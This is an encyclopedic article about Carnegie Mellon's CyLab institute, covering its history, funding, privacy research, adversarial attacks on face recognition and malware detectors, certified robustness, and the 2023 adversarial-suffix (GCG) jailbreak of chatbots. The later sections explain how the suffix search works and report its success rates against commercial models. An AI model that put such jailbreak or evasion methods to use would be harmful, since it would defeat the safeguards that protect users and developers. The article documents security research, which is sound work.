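# Carnegie Mellon CyLab and its research on attacking and securing AI

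## CyLab's founding, leaders, money and range of work, 2003 to 2026

CyLab is the security and privacy institute of Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. The university's departments award the degrees and employ nearly all of the professors. CyLab brings together those who study how computer systems fail, how attackers exploit them and what happens to people's personal data. A good part of their work now concerns artificial intelligence, as a target of attacks or as a tool for attackers and defenders.

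### Founding and leaders

Carnegie Mellon announced CyLab in October 2003, during a bad year for computer viruses and break-ins. The university's CERT Coordination Center, which collects and responds to reports of internet attacks, had received more than 114,000 reports in nine months. CERT was part of the university's Software Engineering Institute, a research centre sponsored by the US Department of Defense. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CyLab Aims to Ensure Safety, Privacy for All Computer Users*, CyLab combined CERT's staff with existing groups in the schools of engineering, computer science and public policy, for a total of more than 50 researchers and 80 students.

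Carnegie Mellon already had a security organisation, CERT, when it founded CyLab. According to Fisher (2003), in *Carnegie Mellon Lab Tackles Cyber-Security*, CERT dealt with the latest attack, while CyLab would look for long-term solutions and bring them to market through industry. Two of CyLab's first projects were a system that recognised people by voice, fingerprint and other traits, and a way to tag packets of internet traffic so that investigators could trace them to the sending machine. Although the institute now has privacy in its name, its founding director, Pradeep Khosla, imagined combining the two projects to trace an attack to a particular person.

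Khosla also wanted to teach 10 million people the basics of computer security within three years. The website built for this, MySecureCyberspace, opened in 2005 and reached a little over 1 million people, according to *Celebrating 15 Years of CyLab* (Lorenzo, 2019).

According to Lorenzo, CyLab started with a $6.1 million grant from the Army Research Office. Carnegie Mellon News' *CyLab Aims To Guarantee Global Cybersecurity*, published around the time of the launch, reports the same sum coming "through" that office for research, development and education. In the same article, the local congressman, Mike Doyle, took credit for securing $2.5 million the year before and $6 million that year. The $2.5 million came before CyLab existed and went to the university's security work in general. The $6 million and the $6.1 million are close enough that they may well be the same appropriation, paid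 out by the Army, so adding all three figures to get $14.6 million would probably count some of the money twice.

Khosla ran the institute while heading the Department of Electrical and Computer Engineering. Richard Pethia, the director of CERT, was co-director, and the computer scientist Mike Reiter was technical director. Virgil Gligor, a security researcher who came from the University of Maryland, was co-director from 2007 to 2015. David Brumley followed, and left the post in 2017 to build up his company, ForAllSecure. Douglas Sicker, head of the Engineering and Public Policy department, was interim director from 1 September 2017. Lorrie Cranor took over on 15 January 2019 after an international search (Tkacik, 2019, *Lorrie Faith Cranor named new director of Carnegie Mellon University's CyLab*). She studies how ordinary people cope with passwords, warnings and privacy notices. She was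 still director on 31 August 2026, when CyLab published *Cyber Innovators Connect to bring together cybersecurity leaders, startups, and investors* (2026).

### Where the money comes from

The types of funding CyLab receives are public, as is what the funder gets in return for some types, but its total budget and the fee a company pays to become a partner are not.

Federal grants mostly go to a named professor through that professor's department, so they would not appear in a CyLab budget even if one were available. One example is the National Science Foundation's early-career award to the cryptographer Aayush Jain. The foundation also funds some things CyLab does as an institution, such as a July 2025 workshop on robot security.

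Companies have funded CyLab from the start. Fisher counted 50 in 2003, including Microsoft, General Motors, Hewlett-Packard and Intel, and those at the higher levels of funding were to have rights to the intellectual property the lab developed. The current partners program has two levels, base and strategic. In its yearly review for 2024–2025, CyLab promises members access to its research, direct contact with faculty, invitations to the annual conference and access to students they might hire. Members can also help define research projects in areas that matter to their business. Cisco, which makes networking equipment, became a strategic partner because its research arm wanted to work with leading university researchers on security. The separate CyLab Venture Network connects young security companies with researchers and investors, and had 29 startups by its second year.

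The only list prices in that review are for sponsoring picoCTF, the free hacking contest for students, and they start at $10,000. The CyLab Security Academy, which offers challenges and courses to students, gives sponsors its financial terms in a private packet.

In a sponsored initiative, by contrast, several companies fund research on one theme, and faculty members compete for the money. The Future Enterprise Security Initiative, which looks for ways to protect company networks without large teams of people, funded 12 proposals in its second round. The sponsors were Amazon Web Services, Cisco, Microsoft, Nokia Bell Labs, the bank PNC and a VMware research fund. According to CyLab's review for 2023–2024, they also worked with the initiative's directors, Lujo Bauer and Vyas Sekar, on the call for proposals and on reviewing the submissions, so they had some say in which questions got money.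 Bauer argues that sponsors know which problems they are struggling with most. That is surely true, but their influence is still relevant when the research concerns things they sell. The terms on intellectual property seem to have loosened since 2003, at least in places. Technology from the newest initiative, which Amazon joined as a founding sponsor in September 2026, should be released as open source, according to CyLab (2026).

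CyLab also gives seed grants, small sums for early work that might later win outside funding. In 2024 it gave $400,000 to 18 students, faculty and staff. In 2025 it gave more than $1 million to 27 projects, or around $40,000 each. The selection committee favoured junior faculty, cross-department teams, and unusual projects that would struggle to find money elsewhere.

The jump from 2024 to 2025 may be smaller than it looks. In 2024 the Future Enterprise initiative's projects had their own list, but the 2025 list uses the initiative's four research themes as headings, so the 2025 total may include money that CyLab used to count separately. Two projects also appear twice in the 2025 list, under different headings, which leaves 25 distinct titles. About half of those titles mention language models or some other kind of AI, which shows where interest has gone. Their subjects range from attacks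 on code-writing models to repairing software flaws.

### What makes a paper CyLab work

There is no clear way to tell which papers count as CyLab's work. CyLab's yearly review for 2024–2025 lists 41 core faculty. Only one of them, the systems scientist Corina Pasareanu, is listed with CyLab as her sole affiliation. The rest hold posts in departments, and their papers often name the department or just the university instead of CyLab.

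Hiring works the same way. CyLab recently ran a university-wide search for new security and privacy professors, to fill eight tenure-track posts over several years. A committee from six departments, led by Bauer, read the applications and drew up a short list, and the departments then chose whom to hire. The first two hires, Joe Calandrino and Niloofar Mireshghallah, joined departments and also went onto CyLab's core list.

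The list includes Bauer, whose group attacks face recognition and malware detectors, and Matt Fredrikson. It does not include Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at the university. Kolter and Fredrikson are both authors of the 2023 paper on adversarial suffixes that made chatbots answer forbidden requests, so CyLab can claim credit for the paper through Fredrikson, but not sole credit.

CyLab is loose about whom it counts as a member. In its 2024–2025 review, it credits a study of poisoned training data to "researchers at CyLab", but the study's senior researcher, Daphne Ippolito of the Language Technologies Institute, is not on the review's core list. CyLab also describes Ruben Martins as a CyLab faculty member there but leaves him off the list. Alessandro Acquisti, an economist of privacy, moved to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2025 and stays connected as a "CyLab Fellow".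 Aryaka, a networking company that joined as a strategic partner, put the core and affiliated membership at more than 100.

A project can reasonably be credited to CyLab if a core faculty member is an author or CyLab funded it. By that rule, much of Carnegie Mellon's best-known work on AI is only partly CyLab's, and some is not CyLab's at all.

### Privacy, accountability and biometrics

Much of CyLab's research has little to do with attacks on AI, and some of it uses machine learning for other purposes, such as measuring password strength. In *Fast, Lean, and Accurate*, Melicher, Ur, Segreti and colleagues (2016) trained a neural network on leaked passwords to predict each character from the ones before it. Multiplying the predicted probabilities gives the probability of a whole password, which the researchers used to estimate how many guesses an attacker would need. They shrank the network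 to hundreds of kilobytes, small enough to run inside a web page and warn people as they type. Bauer, Cranor and Nicolas Christin, all CyLab core faculty, were co-authors.

Cranor spent 2016 as chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, and used the position to argue against forcing people to change their passwords every few months. Many offices still required this, but Cranor wrote that it tends to make people choose weaker passwords.

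CyLab researchers have also long studied privacy policies. Cranor estimates that reading the policy of every website a person visits in a year would take 244 hours, a figure CyLab quotes on its website. Norman Sadeh has used software to read the policies instead. In *MAPS* (2019), Zimmeck, Story, Smullen, Sadeh and colleagues compared what the code of 1,035,853 Android apps did with what their privacy policies disclosed, and found a possible breach of the rules on location data in 12.1% of them. These were only possible breaches because code that could send a location may never run. Sadeh's group has since turned the method into Privacy Label Wiz, a tool that scans an app's code and then asks its developers to confirm or correct a draft of the privacy label that Apple requires.

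Anupam Datta studied company systems that outsiders cannot inspect. For *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings*, Datta, Tschantz and Datta (2015) had simulated web users, identical except for the gender in their Google ad settings, visit job sites, and recorded the ads they were then shown. Google showed a coaching service's ad for jobs paying over $200,000 to the simulated men 1,852 times and to the simulated women 318 times. The experiment showed that the gender setting affected which ads appeared, but it could not establish who was responsible, because the advertiser's choices and rival advertisers' bids also affect who sees an ad.

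With Shayak Sen and Yair Zick, Datta then proposed a way to measure how much each input affects an automated decision. They replace one input, such as a loan applicant's age, with a random value from the population, keep the others fixed, and see how often the decision changes. Two inputs can matter together even when neither matters much alone, so the method averages an input's effect over many combinations with the others. In 2019, Datta and Sen built on this work by founding TruEra with Will Uppington to test and explain companies' AI models. The data company Snowflake bought TruEra's platform in 2024. Datta is no longer on the core list.

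Sauvik Das and colleagues studied whether AI creates new privacy harms or only more of the old ones. They compared 321 documented incidents with a standard classification of privacy harms that the legal scholar Daniel Solove published in 2006, and identified 12 kinds of risk that AI had created or made worse. The new risks include fake pornography with a real person's face, while older ones such as surveillance have worsened because AI systems need so much data. The collection includes only incidents that somebody noticed and reported, so it is weak evidence of how common each harm is.

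Giulia Fanti works on artificial records that have the statistical patterns of real ones and could be shared in their place. Lin, Jain, Wang and colleagues (2020), including Fanti and Sekar, built a generator for records that unfold over time, such as network traffic, and reported up to 43% better fidelity than earlier methods. Protecting privacy is harder, and they found that the standard mathematical guarantee of privacy spoiled the data. Fanti and Sekar later founded Rockfish Data, now one of the startups in the Venture Network.

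Marios Savvides leads CyLab's Biometrics Center, which builds systems to recognise people. Its iris scanner could identify someone from about 12 metres away, including a driver reflected in a car's side mirror. Savvides expects face recognition to bring "a smarter, more pleasant experience" with security systems. Many of his colleagues would worry about the same technology, and some tried to break it.

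### How an attack on a classifier works

Most of CyLab's early research on AI security concerned classifiers, which are programs that assign each input to one of several classes. A classifier might label a photograph as a panda or a file as malware. A neural network classifier takes its input as a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel. It combines these arithmetically with its own stored numbers, called parameters, to calculate a score for each class, and outputs the class with the highest score.

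Training sets the network's parameters. For each labelled example, a formula called the loss measures how wrong the network's answer is. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each parameter, showing the direction and rate at which the loss would change if that parameter moved a little. The training program repeatedly shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, until the answers are good.

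An attacker can use the same calculation backwards. Now the parameters stay fixed and the input moves, in the direction that makes the loss larger. The simplest recipe, from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy's *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), is

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

Here x is the original input, L is the loss and ∇ₓL is its gradient with respect to the input. The attacker moves every pixel up or down by the same small amount, ε, using only the sign of the gradient at that pixel to choose the direction. The result, x′, is an adversarial example, an input changed on purpose, often slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. In the paper's famous example, the network classified a picture as a panda with 57.7% confidence. After a change too faint to see, it classified the picture as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. Bauer has used both animals in the title of a talk on attacks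 against real systems.

Such a small change can have a large effect because, at least in a simple model, the changes to each pixel add up. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of 10,000 pixels, with positive and negative weights of about 0.05 in size. Moving every pixel by 0.01 in the direction that raises the score would raise it by about 10,000 × 0.05 × 0.01, or 5. Random noise of the same size would mostly cancel out. Real networks are not simple sums, but for small changes they often behave enough like them for this to work.

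This method uses the gradient, and computing the gradient requires the model's parameters. An attack with access to the parameters is called a white-box attack. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's answers, as any customer of an online service does. The attacker can change the input slightly, see how the scores change, and estimate the gradient from many such trials, which can take thousands of queries. The attacker can also make an adversarial example on their own model and try it on the target. If it works, the attack has transferred. This happens often because models trained for the same task tend to make similar mistakes.

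All of this assumes that the attacker can set every number in the input. A person standing in front of a camera cannot do that, and neither can someone altering a malicious program, because the program still has to run afterward.

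## Attacks on classifiers and proofs of robustness, 2014 to 2023

### Recovering private facts from a model

Some attackers want private information from a model rather than a wrong answer. In a model inversion attack, they use the model's ordinary answers to work out facts such as a patient's genes or what somebody looks like.

Fredrikson did the first study of this kind at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, before he joined Carnegie Mellon. In *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014) studied warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The right dose can differ tenfold between patients and depends partly on two genes, so medical researchers publish formulas that predict it from a patient's genes, age, weight and medical history. Their hypothetical attacker has such a formula and knows the patient's background and final dose, but not the genes. The attacker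 calculates the dose the formula would predict for each possible variant of a gene, then guesses the variant whose predicted dose best fits the real one, after allowing for how common each variant is.

The researchers fitted a formula to data on 2,644 patients, then attacked the formula. For a gene called VKORC1, always guessing the most common variant would have been right 36% of the time. The attack guessed correctly up to 58% of the time, about 5 percentage points less than a model built specifically to predict that gene's variant. For the other gene, CYP2C9, the attack did no better than guessing.

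The attack on VKORC1 was only about 3 points more accurate for patients whose data was used to build the formula than for 853 others. Most of what the attacker learned therefore came from the general link between the gene and the dose, which applies to anyone who takes warfarin. A patient who refused to take part in the research would have been almost as exposed. The extra 3 points count as a leak from the data, but it is debatable whether the rest does.

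Fredrikson and colleagues also tried a defence called differential privacy, which adds random noise so that no single patient's record can change the formula much. Adding enough noise to stop the attack also made the doses worse. In simulated 90-day trials, the risk of death or other serious harm rose to as much as 1.26 times the risk under the standard practice of starting everyone on the same dose. A fixed starting dose also reveals nothing about anyone's genes, so a hospital would have had no reason to use the noisy formula.

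Fredrikson was at Carnegie Mellon by the time of the next study, *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, 2015), which recovered faces from face recognition models. Face recognition services often return a confidence score with each name. The attacker picks a name, starts from a blank image, and repeatedly changes the pixels to raise the score for that name. The result is roughly the picture that the model rates as most typical of that person.

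The researchers trained three models on photographs of 40 people and reconstructed a face for each name. They showed each reconstruction to paid online workers next to five real photographs and asked which one, if any, showed the same person. For the simplest model, the workers were right 75% of the time overall, and up to 87% when the person was among the five. Random guessing would have been right less than 20% of the time. Each reconstruction took 1.4 seconds on average.

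The other two models were neural networks with hidden layers, and their reconstructions were much blurrier. Jia later wrote in *The Secret Revealer* that earlier attempts on neural networks had "failed to produce convincing results", and presented an attack that worked on deep networks. So the 2015 study is good evidence about small models of a few dozen people, but weaker evidence about large commercial systems. The researchers also found that a simple defence, rounding the service's scores to the nearest 0.05, stopped an attacker who could see only the scores from getting a recognisable face. They did not test whether a smarter attack could get around the rounding.

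### Glasses that fool face recognition

In *Accessorize to a Crime*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016) studied attacks by a person in front of the camera, who cannot control each pixel of the image. The group included Bauer and Mike Reiter, CyLab's first technical director, who had since moved to the University of North Carolina.

The researchers started with the easy case, in which the attacker edits a digital photograph. When the attacker could alter any pixel on the face, every attempt worked, with an average change of only 1.7 on a scale of 0 to 255. Printing such a pattern would ruin it, because printing and scanning introduced an average error of 22.9 per pixel. A real face also moves, so a pattern that works on one photograph may fail on the next.

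The researchers therefore put the whole change on the frames of a pair of glasses, which cover about 6.5% of the image. Bold colours look natural there, so the changes can be large enough to survive printing. To choose the colours, they looked for the pattern r that minimises

Σₓ loss(x + r, t) + κ₁ · TV(r) + κ₂ · NPS(r)

The first term adds up the loss for the target person t over a set of photographs x of the wearer in slightly different poses, so a pattern that works at only one angle scores badly. During the search, the researchers also shifted the frames by up to three pixels and rotated them by up to four degrees, since glasses slip. Total variation (TV) is high when neighbouring pixels differ sharply, and a camera would blur such differences. The non-printability score (NPS) is high for colours that the printer cannot produce. The constants κ₁ and κ₂ set the weights of these two terms.

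Three of the researchers then wore the printed frames, which cost about 22 cents a pair. They attacked two networks, which could recognise 10 and 143 people respectively, including the three researchers. When they tried only to avoid being recognised, they succeeded in 80% to 100% of the images, depending on the wearer and the network. Impersonating a specific person was less reliable. The last column of the table counts only the images in which the network's confidence was also above a threshold that a careful operator might set.

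| People the network knows | Wearer | Target | Success rate | Success rate with threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Bauer | Milla Jovovich | 88% | 48% |
| 10 | Bhagavatula | Sharif | 88% | 75% |
| 10 | Sharif | Clive Owen | 16% | 0% |
| 143 | Bauer | John Malkovich | 100% | 100% |
| 143 | Bhagavatula | Colin Powell | 16% | 0% |
| 143 | Sharif | Carson Daly | 100% | 100% |

Three people are too few to estimate how often the attack would work for the public. The conditions also favored the attackers, who had full access to both networks and stood at a fixed distance, with a neutral expression, in a room without outside windows. Sharif needed larger frames against the smaller network, probably because he was the only one of the three who wore glasses in its training photographs. But the experiment did show that the attack could still work when the frames were printed and photographed, which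 had been in real doubt.

Sharif and colleagues also attacked Face++, a commercial service, without access to its parameters. All four impersonations they tried worked, after an average of 25 to 134 queries, though only with glasses drawn onto digital photographs. A follow-up, *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (2018), reported printed frames that were more robust and less conspicuous.

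### Malware that still has to run

Antivirus companies increasingly use neural networks that read the raw bytes of a program file and estimate whether it is malicious, without running it. An attacker can't alter these bytes freely, because changing a single one can break the program.

In *Malware Makeover*, Lucas, Sharif and colleagues, including Bauer and Reiter (2019), altered malicious programs without changing their behaviour, searching for combinations of changes that made a detector less likely to flag them. They tested 100 programs against three detectors, with ten attempts per program. With full access to a detector, their best attacks got nearly every program past it at least once. With access only to the scores, they got 95%, 92% and 59% of the programs past the three detectors. Random changes of the same kinds got at most four programs through, so the search was essential. To check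 that altered programs still worked, the researchers ran ten pieces of malware before and after the changes, and all ten tried to reach the same files and internet addresses both times.

They then submitted altered versions of a separate set of 95 malicious programs to a service that runs 68 commercial antivirus products. The median number of products that caught a program fell from 55 to between 33 and 36. Random changes alone lowered it to 43, so some of the drop came from products that fail even without a targeted attack. One well-regarded product missed 85% of the programs altered by one version of the attack. About half of the products still caught the typical program, and these results understate the protection of a company that runs several products or monitors what programs do once they start.

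The obvious defence is adversarial training, in which the defender generates adversarial examples and trains the model to label them correctly. This is slow for malware, because a single example can take hours to make. For *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*, Lucas, Pai and colleagues (2023) spread the work over 13 servers, which cut one pass through the training data from several months to between one and ten days. Training on one type of attack reduced that attack's success rate from 90% to 5%. For two other types, training on the attack reduced the rate from 26% to 6% and from 84% to 30%. A detector trained on all three did nearly as well against each. A year later, *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months* reported a method that needed no working adversarial programs, used 91% less computation on average, and produced more robust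 detectors.

These gains are large, but only against attacks the defenders already had. Computer vision researchers had several times published a defence that another group broke soon after, which was the main reason to look for proofs.

### Proofs of robustness

Certified robustness is a mathematical proof that no change smaller than a stated size can alter the model's answer to an input. The size is usually measured with an Lp norm, one of a family of ways to measure distance. The L2 norm, for example, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel.

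Even a small image can be changed in too many ways to check them all. In 2018, Kolter and his student Eric Wong proposed a shortcut called a convex relaxation. Each unit in a typical network outputs zero if its input is negative and passes a positive input on unchanged. The kink at zero makes it very hard to calculate exactly which scores an attacker could reach. Wong and Kolter replaced the kink with a slightly larger region with straight edges, which turns the calculation into a problem that computers can solve efficiently. The resulting set of scores includes every score the attacker could reach, plus some that no attacker could. If the correct class scores highest throughout this set, the attacker cannot change the answer. Otherwise, the method does not show whether an attack exists.

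Corina Pasareanu has worked on exact checking, using automated solvers like those engineers use to verify software. With Divya Gopinath, Guy Katz and Clark Barrett, she built DeepSafe, which groups similar examples to find regions where a network should give every input the same answer, then uses a solver to search each region for exceptions.

Neither approach worked on large networks. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter noted in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) that exact methods had not scaled beyond about 100,000 units, and that no relaxation had worked on ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Their method, randomized smoothing, does not use the network's internal structure. Because Kolter is not on CyLab's core list, this is better described as Carnegie Mellon's work than as CyLab's.

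The method starts with any classifier. Given an image, it makes many copies, adds random noise to every pixel of each copy, classifies them all, and returns the most common answer. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If the classifier gives the winning class on a share p of all possible noisy copies, and p is more than half, then no change with an L2 norm below

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

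can alter the result. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, so R is 0.5 × 1.28, or about 0.64. If p rises to 0.99, R is about 1.16.

The proof works by finding the worst classifier that could have produced the same p. An attacker who changes the image by δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. Cohen and colleagues show that this does the most damage when the border between the classes is flat and at right angles to the shift. The winning class's share then falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), where ‖δ‖ is the size of the change. In the example with p = 0.9, a change of size 0.3 would reduce the share to about 75%, and a change of size 0.64 would reduce it to half, where the winning class could lose. Since the real classifier cannot do worse than this, its answer is safe against any smaller change.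 Knowing only p, no one can guarantee more, because the real classifier might be the worst one.

Nobody can test every noisy copy, so Cohen and colleagues estimated p from 100,000 copies per image. They used a cautious lower estimate, which left at most a 0.1% chance of a false certificate for each image. Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds, while classifying one with 100 copies took 0.15 seconds.

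They measured certified accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier gets right with a certificate of at least a given radius. On 500 ImageNet photographs, it was 49% at a radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0, 19% at 2.0 and 12% at 3.0. A radius of 1.0 is enough to change 100 pixels by 25 each on the 0 to 255 scale, or 1,000 pixels by 8. More noise allows a larger certified radius but makes the images harder to recognise. Without an attack, the classifier with the best result at 0.5 got 67% of photographs right, while the one with the best result at 3.0 got 44%. In 2022 Kolter, Nicholas Carlini and others raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 to 71% by using an image generator to remove the noise before classifying. The remaining 29% of photographs were still misclassified or uncertified against these quite small changes.

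Fredrikson's group went back to certifying the network itself. In *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) used a Lipschitz bound, a limit on how fast a score can change as the input changes. If the bound for a class is K, then changing the input by ε can move that class's score by at most K × ε. The network gets one extra class, "abstain", with its own score:

abstain score = the largest, over every other class i, of yᵢ + (Kᵢ + Kⱼ) · ε

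Here j is the leading class and yᵢ is the score of class i. The formula covers the worst case, in which the leader's score falls and its rival's rises as fast as the bounds allow. Suppose the leader has a score of 5, its only rival has 3, and both bounds are 2. For ε = 0.4, the abstain score is 3 + 4 × 0.4 = 4.6. This is below the leader's score, so no change of that size can alter the answer. For ε = 0.6, the abstain score is 5.4, so the network abstains.

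Others had tried Lipschitz bounds and found them too loose to be useful. A simple bound multiplies together the most that each layer can stretch its input, and on ordinary networks the product is enormous. This work addresses the problem during training. "Abstain" is never the correct label, so the network is penalized whenever its scores change too steeply for a certificate, and training flattens them. Leino and colleagues also proved that, in principle, a single bound for the whole network can certify any set of points that separate bounds around each point could. Training might still fail to find a network that does this, but their results suggest it often gets close enough. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, they certified 63% of test images at a radius of 1.58, several percentage points more than earlier methods.

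These certificates are certain, whereas those from smoothing are 99.9% likely to hold, and they take almost no computation once the network is trained. However, they require a network built for the purpose, while smoothing works with any classifier.

### Whether the proofs cover the right attacks

Bauer and his colleagues have long argued that Lp norms are a poor measure of how different two images look to people. Shifting a photograph slightly to the left changes nearly every pixel, so the Lp distance is large, but a person would hardly notice. In a 2018 paper, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter showed that images a small distance apart can also look different. Online participants often took original images and versions altered within the usual Lp limits for different objects or digits. Sharif's doctoral thesis, *Practical Inference-Time Attacks*, which CyLab helped to fund, concluded that attacks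 within these limits have little practical importance for security.

Suppose the frames of the glasses cover 3,260 pixels and change each of a pixel's three colour values by 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1. The L2 norm of the change is √(3,260 × 3 × 0.2²), or about 20. That is more than six times the largest radius in Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet results, so their certificates would not protect against someone wearing the glasses. Distance is even less meaningful for malware, because a one-byte change can break a program that would still run with thousands of other bytes changed.

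The guarantee is narrow, but within the radius it holds against every attacker, including ones with methods that nobody has thought of yet. Adversarial training cannot offer that. Cohen and colleagues also suspected that other kinds of noise would give certificates for other kinds of change. These points seem a fair defence of the research but a weak argument for relying on it in a product. The 2023 paper on adversarial suffixes remarked that robust vision defences are rarely used in practice.

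Bauer also objects to relying on average success rates. The six impersonations in the table succeeded 68% of the time on average, but four worked at least 88% of the time and two worked 16% of the time. An attacker would choose a target from among those four. Attackers can also try repeatedly, and one version of the malware attack that succeeded in only half of its attempts against one detector got at least 92% of the programs through over ten attempts. In later work with Weiran Lin and others, Bauer proposed measuring how well a model resists attacks from one chosen group of classes to another, such as strangers trying to pass as any member of staff.

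Certified accuracy is also an average, so it could be high even if a few people are easy to impersonate. But each certificate applies to a single input, so an operator can check whether the answer for each face at the door comes with a guarantee, and send anyone whose answer doesn't to a guard.

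## Attacks on language models and the defences that followed, 2023 to 2026

Kolter and Fredrikson had both worked on proofs of robustness for image classifiers before they turned to chatbots in 2023. A chatbot runs on a large language model, a neural network that predicts how a text continues. The model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

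Developers first train the model on a vast amount of text from the internet, including material they would not want a chatbot to repeat. They then train it on examples of good behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests. In a December talk, *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Kolter (2023) compared this second stage to plastering over the knowledge instead of erasing it. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a chatbot to comply with a request its developers trained it to refuse. People were already writing jailbreaks by hand, but automated searches for them had mostly failed. Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind and a different set of colleagues had reported this failure only a month before he and Kolter's group published a search that worked.

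### The adversarial suffix

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, left the user's request unchanged and added a 20-token "adversarial suffix" after it. The suffix can be gibberish, because a forbidden answer is a failure whatever the prompt looks like. This avoids the old argument about how to measure a small change to an image, but a guarantee against small changes would also be little help.

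The search needs a number to improve. Zou and colleagues used the probability that the model's reply opens by agreeing, with "Sure, here is" and a restatement of the request:

loss = −log p(opening | request + suffix)

The probability of the opening is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If an opening had four tokens with a probability of 0.1 each, the loss would be 9.2. A suffix that raised each probability to 0.9 would lower the loss to 0.4. The researchers did not have to specify the rest of the answer, since a model that has begun to comply usually continues. The opening also restates the request, which keeps the search from finding a suffix that only changes the subject to something harmless.

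An attacker can change a pixel slightly in the direction of the gradient, but can only change a token by replacing it with another. The gradient still gives a rough estimate of how a replacement would change the loss, but the estimate is often wrong because the change is so large. Zou and colleagues therefore used the gradient only to shortlist replacements, then ran the model to see which ones lowered the loss.

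The method, called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), shortlisted 256 candidates for each of the suffix's 20 positions, giving 5,120 possible swaps. At each step it tested 512 of these, chosen at random, and kept the best. After 500 steps it had tested 256,000 swaps, a tiny fraction of all possible suffixes. GCG differs from the earlier AutoPrompt method mainly in considering every position at each step instead of just one. Kolter described it as about the simplest way to use a gradient here.

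To find a suffix that worked on more than one request, the researchers added up the losses for 25 requests and searched for a single suffix that lowered the total. They could also add up losses from several models in the same way.

### How often it worked

For testing, the researchers wrote AdvBench, a set of 500 harmful requests and 500 harmful strings that a model should never produce. An attack on a request counted as a success if the model made a reasonable attempt to comply, even if its answer was wrong or useless. Scoring sometimes required human judgement. When Kolter demonstrated the attack in his talk, he said he had no idea whether the chatbot's instructions would work.

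The first tests were white-box attacks on models that anyone could download. On Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat, a single GCG suffix worked on 84% of 100 requests that the search had not used. AutoPrompt, an older method, reached 35%, and two other older methods reached at most 1%. On Vicuna-7B, which had weaker safeguards, GCG and AutoPrompt both reached 98%, so GCG's improvement mattered mainly against the better-protected model.

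The group had not planned to attack commercial chatbots. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers Discover New Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, Zifan Wang, a former student who had moved to the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco, decided to try the attack on ChatGPT while the group was discussing its results. To their surprise, it worked. They then used suffixes built on Vicuna and Guanaco, two open model families, to test 388 requests on commercial models whose parameters they had never seen.

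| Model | Request alone | One suffix | Any of several suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM-2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

In the last column, an attack counts as a success if any suffix worked, which is reasonable for an attacker who can keep trying. The PaLM-2 figures are not quite comparable with the others. PaLM-2's answers varied between attempts, so the researchers took eight answers each time and counted a success if any complied. These numbers come from the paper's results table. The paper's text gives slightly different ones, including 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4.

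The researchers warned against concluding from the table that newer models were safer. Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT conversations, so it was partly a copy of GPT-3.5, and attacks usually transfer better between a model and its copy. Anthropic's chat website also seemed to screen prompts before passing them to Claude. Neither point explains why the attack worked on PaLM-2. Kolter thought the most likely reason was that all these models learn from much the same internet text and pick up the same odd patterns, though he called this a hypothesis.

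A low success rate for an automatic search for attacks also does not prove that a model is robust. With some rewording by hand, the researchers got Claude 2 to comply in a few cases where the search had failed. Kolter took this to mean that the search was not good enough yet, since a good one should do at least as well as a person.

### Disclosure and reaction

The researchers told OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic about the attack before publishing. Metz (2023) reported in the *New York Times* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic heard "earlier in the week", so they had a few days at most. Researchers who find a flaw in ordinary software often give the vendor about 90 days to fix it. Waiting that long would probably have achieved less here, because nobody knew how to fix the underlying problem.

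The companies were able to block particular strings. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #17* mentioned "preliminary measures", and Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, reported that one published suffix no longer worked on ChatGPT or Bard, Google's chatbot. None of the companies claimed to have a general fix. In their statements to Metz, Anthropic said there was "more work to be done", OpenAI thanked the researchers and said it was working on robustness, and Google said it would keep improving Bard's guardrails.

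Somesh Jha, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison who also worked for Google, called the paper "a game changer", though he was not a neutral judge because he had written the 2015 model inversion study with Fredrikson. Metz also connected the paper with a dispute over Meta's decision to let anyone download its models. The attack gave critics a new argument, since the researchers had used open models to break closed ones.

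Publishing the code was more debatable than publishing the idea. On the project's website, Zou and colleagues argued that the techniques were simple, that similar ones were already in print, and that any determined team would have found them. They also argued that the extra harm would be small for now because handwritten jailbreaks were easy to find. In the slides *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned LLMs*, Wang, Zou and colleagues added that they wanted to raise the alarm before companies let such models act on their own.

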